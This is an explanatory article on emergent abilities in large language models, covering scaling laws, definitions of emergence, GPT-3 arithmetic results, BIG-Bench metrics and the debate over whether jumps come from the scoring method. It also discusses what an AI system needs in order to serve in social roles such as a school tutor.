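# Emergent capabilities of large language models and the near-future social roles of AI

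## What scale, emergence and social roles mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. As developers have built bigger models, some have been able to do things that smaller ones cannot do at all, such as three-digit addition, a much-cited early example. Researchers call these emergent abilities, but they disagree about whether the abilities appear suddenly, whether the jumps come from how people score the answers, and whether anyone can forecast them. People already use the models as tutors, advisers, companions, co-workers and research assistants. Schools, employers and regulators therefore need some idea of what models will be able to do in these roles over the next few years, and what else must be in place before anyone relies on them.

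### From tokens to agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, the software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

The result depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers of which large models have billions or even trillions. According to a guide from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these numbers start out random. During training, a program feeds the model real text, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the model picks up facts that nobody typed in, such as that apples grow on trees.

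Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the compute, and the three usually grow together.

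Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, and developers track its progress with the pretraining loss. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.6, and 1 gives 0. The loss is averaged over a long text, and a lower average means better predictions.

Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this regularity, and in its simplest form it looks like this:

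L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that such power laws held for parameters, data and compute, with trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude. They added that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The philosopher Havlík (2025) discusses the power-law result in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*

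A school that wants to know whether a model can teach fractions learns very little from the model's loss. It needs a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so testers often use few-shot prompting. They put a few solved examples before the question, such as three fraction sums with answers before a fourth without one, and let the model continue the text. The model's parameters do not change during the test. Much of the early evidence about emergence comes from these tests.

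Post-training comes after pretraining and turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reasoning models have learned through reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before they answer. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, files and a memory, and takes many steps towards a goal. A tutoring agent might look up a pupil's last homework, set an exercise, mark it and write a note to the teacher.

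These later stages complicate the meaning of scale, because two models with the same number of parameters can now differ greatly in what they can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), capability gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from larger pretraining runs.

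### Three claims in one word

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that popularized the term, defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As CSET points out, that definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. So a person who calls an ability emergent may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that small models lack it and large ones have it, that it appears suddenly, or that nobody could have predicted it.

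They can be far apart. Suppose a developer trains eight models, each with ten times the compute of the previous one, and gives them all the same fractions test, where guessing earns no points.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 14% | 26% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 74% | 86% |

The smallest model can hardly do fractions and the largest does them well, so the ability is absent at first and present later. But the improvement from each model to the next is the same size, and a straight line through the first four results would have correctly predicted the last four. CSET makes the same point with basketball players, who developed abilities they lacked at age five through many small improvements.

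Suddenness and unpredictability are also separate properties. A score might stay at zero for six models and then jump to 80%, yet a researcher tracking a smoother quantity might have forecast the jump. (Some argue that many of the reported jumps are artefacts of the scoring rule.) A score might also rise irregularly, without any large step, in a pattern nobody could have extrapolated. Whether a rise counts as sudden always depends on which models exist. If a developer trains only two models, and the larger has a hundred times the compute of the smaller, a large difference between their scores doesn't show whether the ability rose steeply or gradually at the sizes in between.

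The choice of definition matters because influential documents use different ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "emergent capabilities" in its glossary as those that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training. The invented example of a fractions ability meets the formal 2022 definition but not this one. In *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single molecule. He writes that sudden change and unpredictability often accompany novelty, but that no one has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

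The two stronger claims, though, are the ones that matter for planning. An education ministry can prepare for an ability that improves steadily. But if abilities jump without warning, past models are a poor guide to the next one, and CSET worries in particular that dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has time to respond.

### A broader sense and a stricter one

CSET also describes an older and much wider meaning of emergence. Programmers choose a network's structure and learning procedure, but not what its billions of parameters end up encoding, so the finished model's abilities are "discovered, not designed". In this sense every ability of a trained network is emergent, including the ones that improved smoothly.

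Havlík defends a version of this view. He argues that if people had only ever built large models, nobody could define an emergent ability by comparison with small ones, yet the abilities would still exist and have causes. He locates emergence in the interactions of many simple units, whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by studying each unit separately, and he thinks that arguments about metrics and thresholds miss this. He may be right, but a property that every ability shares cannot help anyone predict which ability will appear next. The broad sense is useful mainly as a reason for testing. If nobody designed the abilities, someone has to look for them, and a failed search proves little, since asking a model to work step by step, for instance, can greatly improve its mathematics with no further training.

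Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to keep the word for something much narrower. They start from the study of complex systems. To predict how a fluid flows, an engineer can work with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure and ignore the position and momentum of each molecule. A few large-scale variables stand in for a vast number of small ones, and the predictions still hold. This is coarse-graining, and the three authors treat it as the minimum for any claim of emergence. An abrupt change is not required. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

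- Adding more components produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- The system goes through a rapid change of phase, as water does when it freezes.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
- It finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
- What it has acquired on one task lets it solve different ones.

To show emergence in a language model, then, researchers have to find a small set of internal variables that explains an ability without reference to the individual parameters. One candidate is a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues take the case seriously but stop short of calling it emergence, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the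 model used it to predict moves.

The three authors find jumps on benchmarks less convincing. A score records only a network's output, so it cannot show whether anything inside has reorganised. The comparison with freezing water is also shaky. Water freezes as one quantity, temperature, falls, while "scale" on a graph stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a mass of human writing, or both. The writing matters especially because of where a model's knowledge comes from. In a crystal, complicated order comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules, which the three call "knowledge-out" emergence. They call a language model a "knowledge-in" system because it takes in structured knowledge from its training text, and training adjusts every part individually. Good performance may therefore reflect only what training put there. Outsiders seldom know what the text contained, so they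 often cannot rule out that a model memorised something close to the test questions. Even a real discontinuity would not prove emergence. No one would call it emergence when a broken program starts working because a programmer added its missing final loop.

This standard is demanding, and hardly anyone has applied it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt it in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and observe that most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 paper's catalogue remain untested against it, so the doubt is mostly about missing evidence. In practice, the question matters for generalisation. An AI tutor with a compact internal grasp of fractions should cope with a mistake that appears in no textbook, while one that relies on stored near-matches may not. A school can check this without a theory of the network's internals by inventing some unusual mistakes and testing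 the tutor on them.

### What it takes to fill a social role

A social role is a position that other people recognise, with expected tasks, standards of conduct, and someone answerable for failure. Being able to explain fractions therefore does not make anyone a school's tutor. The standards also differ between roles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely, depressed and have no one to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This is a defensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it looks like a malfunction in a mental-health screener.

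Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet norms appropriate to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. For example, an AI tutor that only satisfied preferences would give a pupil the answers instead of teaching, if the pupil preferred that. The parties may not agree on the norms, however, and *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that talk of "human values" tends to confuse technical questions about a system's behaviour with disputes over whose values count.

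Whether an AI system can fill a role depends on ability, reliability, permission and acceptance. Suppose a secondary school is considering an AI maths tutor for its first-year pupils. Ability is whether the model can do the work at all, which means explaining a method, finding the error in a pupil's working and choosing a sensible next exercise.

Reliability is whether an AI tutor explains things correctly all year, including when pupils are tired or type their questions badly. Small error rates add up. If a lesson contains 30 explanations, and each independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole lesson is free of errors is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 90% per explanation it would be about 4%, and at 99.9% about 97%. Steady improvement in single answers can therefore turn a useless tutor into a usable one rather quickly, even if the underlying ability has not jumped.

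Permission covers the law, data-protection rules, the school's own policy and its contracts. It also covers who answers for mistakes, which is harder to settle than with a human tutor. Earp and colleagues describe relationships between people and AI as "layered", because the company that provides the system shapes what happens between them. The company may also update the model during a term, so pupils in March may not have quite the same tutor that the school approved in September.

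Acceptance is whether pupils, parents and teachers are willing to use an AI tutor and keep using it. A tutor that passes every test but that pupils stop using after two weeks has not filled the role. People can also accept an AI system widely without proof that it does its job well. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small share of those users show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement.

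Scaling curves and ordinary benchmarks measure ability, usually under tidy conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between such results and performance in real use. Comparisons with professionals can also give some evidence of reliability if they count serious errors as well as measuring average quality. A field trial of an AI tutor in a school can test both ability and reliability, and can show whether pupils keep using the tutor, though only for that tutor in that setting. Records of use and opinion surveys mostly measure acceptance. Laws, policies and contracts determine permission, and they change only when somebody decides to change them, even if test scores improve.

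## Abilities that appeared in larger models: the first evidence

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had also trained seven smaller versions on the same amount of text, so researchers could compare eight models that differed mainly in size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave all eight the same few-shot arithmetic tests, with 2,000 random problems of each kind, and counted only exactly correct answers. The results for three-digit addition became the standard example of an emergent ability.

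| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.3×10²⁰ | 6.4×10²⁰ | 1.4×10²¹ | 2.4×10²¹ | 4.8×10²¹ | 1.2×10²² | 2.3×10²² | 3.1×10²³ |
| Correct answers | 0.15% | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.55% | 0.75% | 0.90% | 8.4% | 80.4% |

A scaling curve is a table like this drawn as a graph, with one dot for each model. The horizontal axis shows training compute, usually on a scale where each equal step multiplies it by ten, and the vertical axis shows the score. A horizontal line marks the score from guessing, which is close to zero for a sum whose answer must be typed out, 25% for a question with four options and 50% for a yes-or-no question. In the typical picture of emergence, the dots stay near the guessing line for several models and then rise above it. GPT-3's first six dots stay below 1% while compute grows about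 fiftyfold. The seventh, at about 2×10²² FLOP, is clearly above the line, and the eighth is at 80%.

The model could have memorised the answers, so Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions. The model also often failed to carry a one, which looks more like a calculation error than a failure of recall.

On many other tasks, the same eight models' performance changed much more smoothly with size. Translation improved steadily, for example, and fake news articles became harder to tell from human ones, with some fluctuation. Readers correctly distinguished the smallest model's articles from human ones 76% of the time, but the largest model's only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

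### Steady loss, surprising abilities

By early 2022 there were enough such cases for a group at the AI company Anthropic to treat them as a policy problem. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model's loss falls predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and three-digit sums are such a tiny part of it that a sudden improvement in them barely changes the average.

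They worried about the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Predictable loss makes a large model a safer investment, because a developer can calculate in advance how much general performance its money will buy, and this speeds up development. But neither the developer nor a regulator can predict from the loss curve which specific abilities the model will have, and some of those could be harmful.

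Some of their examples are stronger than others. The 280-billion-parameter version of Gopher, a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, scored 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while its small versions stayed under 30%. In a family of Google models for writing programs, doubling the model's size raised the share of problems solved from 6% to 13%, which is a real gain, but the smaller model could already solve some of the problems.

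Ganguli and colleagues also argued that abilities can go unnoticed in a finished model until someone types the right request. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. This may be the more practical warning for social roles, because a school that approves a model as a maths tutor also gets the model's other abilities.

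### Putting a number on a jump

Researchers needed more than a handful of striking graphs. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 test tasks, supplied them in 2022, along with two scores for the shape of a scaling curve:

linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

Here I is the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. Each d is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. In the invented fractions test of the previous section, all seven steps were 12 points and the total gain was 84, so linearity and breakthroughness both equal 7. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the linearity is 2.9 and the breakthroughness is 321. The two large steps at the end raise the mean but have little effect on the median step, which is only 0.25 points.

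The breakthroughness score is sensitive to tiny differences among the small models. If the typical step between them had been 0.05 points instead of 0.25, the score would have been five times higher, though the difference would have been invisible on a graph. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used the two scores to choose 12 linear and 6 breakthrough tasks, but found the scores insufficient and resorted to checking the curves by hand.

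The evidence from the best-known examples is also weak. Berti and colleagues name three BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness: spotting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements, and a modified form of arithmetic, of which only the arithmetic looks solid. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) left out the figures-of-speech task because its test set was too small and its results too noisy. The 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities lists the chemical elements task among those that improve smoothly.

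### The 2022 catalogue

That catalogue came from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected results from several model families. Two of the researchers sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 (about a third) as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were noisy or unrelated to model size.

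They also examined which kinds of task were most often emergent. Social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the five categories with the highest share of emergent tasks, while arithmetic had a relatively low share. This may be relevant to AI tutors and companions, but most categories had fewer than twenty tasks, and they saw no clear trend.

The paper's table of thresholds lists the model at which each ability first appeared. A selection:

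| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after extra training | LaMDA | 8.9×10¹⁹ | 40M |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3×10²² | 7.1B |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3×10²² | 13B |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3×10²³ | 68B |
| Following instructions, after extra training | FLAN | 1.3×10²³ | 68B |
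| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1×10²³ | 175B |
| Truthful answers to trick questions | Gopher | 5.0×10²³ | 280B |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5×10²⁴ | 540B |

Some of these entries are techniques. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include the intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On Google's LaMDA models, this beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP. (Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a popular summary by two of the paper's authors, gives 10²², a tenth of the paper's figure.) Extra training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP. A researcher who had tried either technique only on a small model would reasonably have rejected it.

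Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the results of smaller models, and that further scaling might bring more. Their main candidates were tasks on which performance had stayed flat as models grew, including Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move and a set of Python programming problems.

### Word in Context

The history of the table's Word in Context result shows how easily people misread a failure. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For "bank" in "she sat on the bank of the river" and "the bank refused the loan," the correct answer is no. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings of the question, and none worked well.

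Brown and colleagues cautiously suggested that GPT-3 did poorly on the test because it processes each word using only the words before it. A bidirectional model also uses the words after it, which ought to help when the task is to look back and compare two pieces of text. This explanation is plausible because GPT-3 was also weak on other comparison tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. And BERT-Large, a far smaller bidirectional model trained specifically for the test, scored 69.6%. Brown and colleagues proposed building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

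Chinchilla, a later one-directional model from DeepMind with somewhat more training compute than GPT-3, also failed to beat guessing on Word in Context, which seemed to fit the idea that reading in one direction was the problem. Then Google trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction. Performance on the task jumped well above chance between the version with 62 billion parameters, which used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion. Both had trained on 780 billion tokens, so better data probably doesn't explain the difference.

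The result refutes the original idea only in part. BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with special training, could do the task at a small fraction of the size, so scaling was sufficient but not necessary. But anyone who had concluded in 2020 that models like GPT-3 could not learn this task at any size would have been proved wrong within two years.

### How much the curves can bear

Many of the curves are based on very few models. The paper lists eight sizes of GPT-3 and thirteen of LaMDA, but only four each of Gopher and Chinchilla and three of PaLM. Gopher's two largest versions differ more than fortyfold in compute, and its whole rise on MMLU, from near 25% to 60%, happens between them, so nobody can tell how steep it was. The last step of GPT-3's addition curve has the same problem, since it spans a factor of about fourteen. Each threshold in the table is therefore only the first model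 to succeed on a sparse list. Each point is also usually a single training run, and a rerun with another random seed might score differently, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found in small-scale experiments.

A second reason for caution came from a check in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. LaMDA models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP scored near chance, but their loss on the correct answers kept falling as training compute increased. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, its loss on that answer drops from 9.2 to 4.6, but it still gets the question wrong nearly every time. The models were therefore improving while their scores stayed flat, and critics soon argued that the scoring rule had produced the later jump.

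On the three multiple-choice tasks in that check, the loss fell on the wrong answers as well as the correct ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses on right and wrong answers separated only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose at the same point. So for these tasks, a falling loss on the correct answer did not mean that the model was getting better at telling it from the others. Wei and colleagues concluded that the loss did not explain the jumps or make it possible to predict where they would occur.

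### Thresholds that moved

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data or training could lower it. For example, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not. It had about a third of GPT-3's parameters and was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. The paper suggested that PaLM's training text, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, may have helped, as may design changes such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody had tested these differences one at a time because doing so would have taken too much compute.

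The clearest case came in February 2023, when Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that a model with 13 billion parameters scored 46.9% on MMLU, against 43.9% for GPT-3 with 175 billion. In the 2022 catalogue, models of around 10 billion parameters had done no better than guessing on this exam. Meta trained the LLaMA model on a trillion tokens of filtered public text, compared with 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. By the six-operations rule, that comes to about 8×10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The threshold had therefore fallen in both compute and parameters, and by more than a factor of ten in parameters.

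Developers had a commercial reason to keep training small models on more text. For a fixed training budget, some balance of parameters and text gives the lowest loss. But a small model is cheaper to run, so training it on much more text than that balance suggests can save money overall. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's later small models as trained far beyond that balance. Touvron and colleagues could already run the earlier LLaMA-13B on a single graphics processor, and a regulator who had used the 2022 table to decide which models to test would have skipped it.

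Pretraining loss might be a more consistent measure than model size, because it reflects data quality as well as compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* plotted performance on three BIG-Bench tasks against loss for models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the curves still had a clear tipping point. However, loss is hard to compare between model families because each developer trains on a different mixture of text.

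## Are the jumps produced by the way ability is measured?

In the 2022 data, the models' loss on correct answers kept falling while their scores stayed at the level of guessing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo built a general argument on such observations in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They define emergence as sharp, unpredictable changes in a model's output as models grow, and they think the scoring rule produces many of the reported cases. In their view, the models improve steadily, but an all-or-nothing metric hides most of the improvement until the answers are almost entirely right.

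### From smooth loss to steep scores

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose the average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (N / c)^α, with α below zero

Loss is −ln p, so the probability p of the correct token rises smoothly too:

p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose that a test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and an error in one token has no bearing on the others, then

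accuracy ≈ p^L

Suppose a model is writing a five-digit number, with one token per digit, and p is its chance of getting each digit right. It gets all five digits right about 3% of the time if p is 0.5, 59% if p is 0.9, and 95% if p is 0.99. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the chance of a correct digit, but it makes a correct number about 19 times as likely.

The table applies these formulas to an invented family of models whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in parameters.

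| Parameters | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Correct tokens | 20% | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Correct five-token answers | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| Average wrong tokens per answer | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The share of correct tokens rises without any obvious jump, while the share of correct answers is negligible for the first two models and then rises sharply. The last row corresponds to token edit distance, a more forgiving score used by Schaeffer and colleagues. It is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, which is roughly L × (1 − p).

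Gaps between model sizes can make the rise look even sharper, and so can short tests. A 100-question test is too short to detect a success rate of 0.03%, so the smallest model appears to have no ability.

### Do errors come independently?

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that this is false, but say that the resulting curves still resemble the published ones. In their appendix, they also assume, falsely, that every token is equally hard, and they use an approximation that they acknowledge is crude.

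Errors lower an all-or-nothing score less when they cluster in the same answers. If a model gets half its digits right, but each number is either entirely right or entirely wrong, its accuracy on five-digit answers is 50%, not the 3% expected if errors were independent. As the model improves, that accuracy rises at the same rate as its per-digit accuracy, p. So the scoring rule produces a steep curve only to the extent that errors are spread across answers.

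*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of error when it tested several models, including some leading ones from 2025, on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. One common error was a wrong carry in a column whose digits summed to 9 or 10. These errors looked largely independent, so the chance of avoiding them all followed a formula like p^L, with L counting those columns instead of all the digits. The other common error was misalignment, in which the model shifted one of the numbers by a few places, which can ruin the whole sum at once. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were wrong carries, while most of GPT-5's were misalignments. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits numbers into three-digit tokens. A longer sum could therefore be easier than a shorter one, whereas under p^L accuracy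 would fall with every added digit.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts. They report that the independent-error formula fits badly. Accuracy tends to stay close to 100% on short tasks and then fall as tasks get longer, which they explain by small internal errors that accumulate until they cross a threshold. Both studies varied task length, not model size, so they do not test the argument about scale directly. In Raju and Netrapalli's replacement formula, a steady reduction in noise can still cause a fairly steep rise in accuracy. The general mechanism therefore still holds, but p^L is unreliable for exact numbers.

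### Three tests of the idea

Schaeffer and colleagues first collected new answers from the GPT-3 family on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when they counted only exact answers, but smoothly when they scored the same answers by token edit distance. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

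This is good evidence that "no ability" often means "too little ability for this test to detect", but weaker evidence that nothing abrupt happened, because OpenAI's public interface offered only four model sizes (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). It did not offer the 13-billion-parameter version, where the published addition scores had started to rise sharply, so the new curves could not have shown a bend at that point.

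The published scores on three-digit addition suggest that accuracy per digit also jumped. If each answer needed three independent digits, accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the score. That gives about 11% for the smallest of the eight models, 21% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 44% for the 13-billion one and 93% for the largest. These figures are rough because about half of the answers have four digits. Random digits would be right 10% of the time, so the small models were making some progress that the overall score barely showed. But accuracy per digit rose by only about 10 points while the model grew more than fiftyfold, then more than doubled when the model doubled in size. Part of that jump could be another threshold effect, because a program that always picks the likeliest digit turns a slight lead in probability into a correct answer. Still, all-or-nothing scoring does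 not account for the whole jump.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence by the breakthroughness score. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases in the hand-sorted list of emergent abilities. One was exact string match, which requires the whole output to be right. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise.

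That percentage is less telling than it looks, because a popular scoring rule will account for many cases of anything. Schaeffer and colleagues have a better argument, which is that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and the jumps did not show up under the others. They also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and re-scored them with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves. The jumps disappeared. Chance may have contributed some cases as well. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are nearly 90,000 combinations in which someone could find a jump. (The paper puts the number at around a million, which looks like a slip.)

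For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergence. One set of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by giving a network credit only if it classified every handwritten character in a short sequence correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced the ones reported in language models.

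The paper says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but not that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer goes further in Stanford HAI's news article about the work, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper's evidence, two arithmetic tasks and a survey of benchmarks, is too narrow to support that forecast.

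### When only the exact answer will do

The same year, Jason Wei, who led the 2022 catalogue, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric but argues that the jumps still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei considers partial credit for it arbitrary and of little use in judging whether the model can add.

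Wei's reply is strong for anyone deciding whether to use a model. A pupil whose tutor gets four digits out of five right has still learned a wrong answer, and in many jobs one bad step spoils the result. The all-or-nothing score may therefore distort the model's progress but describe its usefulness fairly accurately. Wei's point doesn't show that something sudden happened inside the model, though. If usefulness follows p^L, where p is the accuracy on each step and L is the number of steps, it can rise quickly even when the underlying skill grows slowly.

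He also disputes that softer metrics always remove the jump. On a BIG-Bench task involving the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss has a large kink. He plots several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit, and performance still rises sharply at the same scale. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. This pattern is especially hard to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring, because if p rises steadily, p^L must rise too. A real decline in the score therefore means that something besides the scoring method was changing.

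Other critics argued that the jumps would vanish if the horizontal axis were linear instead of logarithmic. Wei replotted one of the arithmetic curves that way, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. Others argued that one extra parameter would surely not take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy, so every curve must be smooth if enough models are plotted. Wei accepts this in theory, but replies that developers build each model several times larger than the last, and that a flat stretch followed by a rise is hard to extrapolate even if the curve is smooth.

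### A threshold in the loss

The most substantial experimental reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models used the same tokenizer and the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and nearly all had the same design. This removes many of the differences that make companies' models hard to compare. They trained the three main models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them on 12 sets of questions after roughly every 43 billion tokens.

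Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well. On eight of the 12 tests, which covered trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 11%. The number applies only to this text and tokenizer, so another developer could not use it as a warning threshold.

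Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Neither showed real improvement before the same threshold, which seriously undermines the view that thresholds come only from discontinuous scores. But they did not re-score GSM8K, where a model must produce an exact final answer after several steps of working, so the p^L argument could still apply there. The scores also climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the threshold marks where an ability starts to grow rather than a sudden jump to mastery.

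### What a falling Brier score means

Both sides rely on the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). A lower score is better.

A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without learning anything about the questions. Suppose two models know nothing about a four-option exam in which A, B, C and D are correct equally often. The first always gives A a probability of 100%. Its Brier score is 0 when A is correct and 1² + 1² = 2 in the other three-quarters of cases, so its average is 1.5. The second gives each option 25% on every question and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which is half the first model's score, although it knows no more about the answers.

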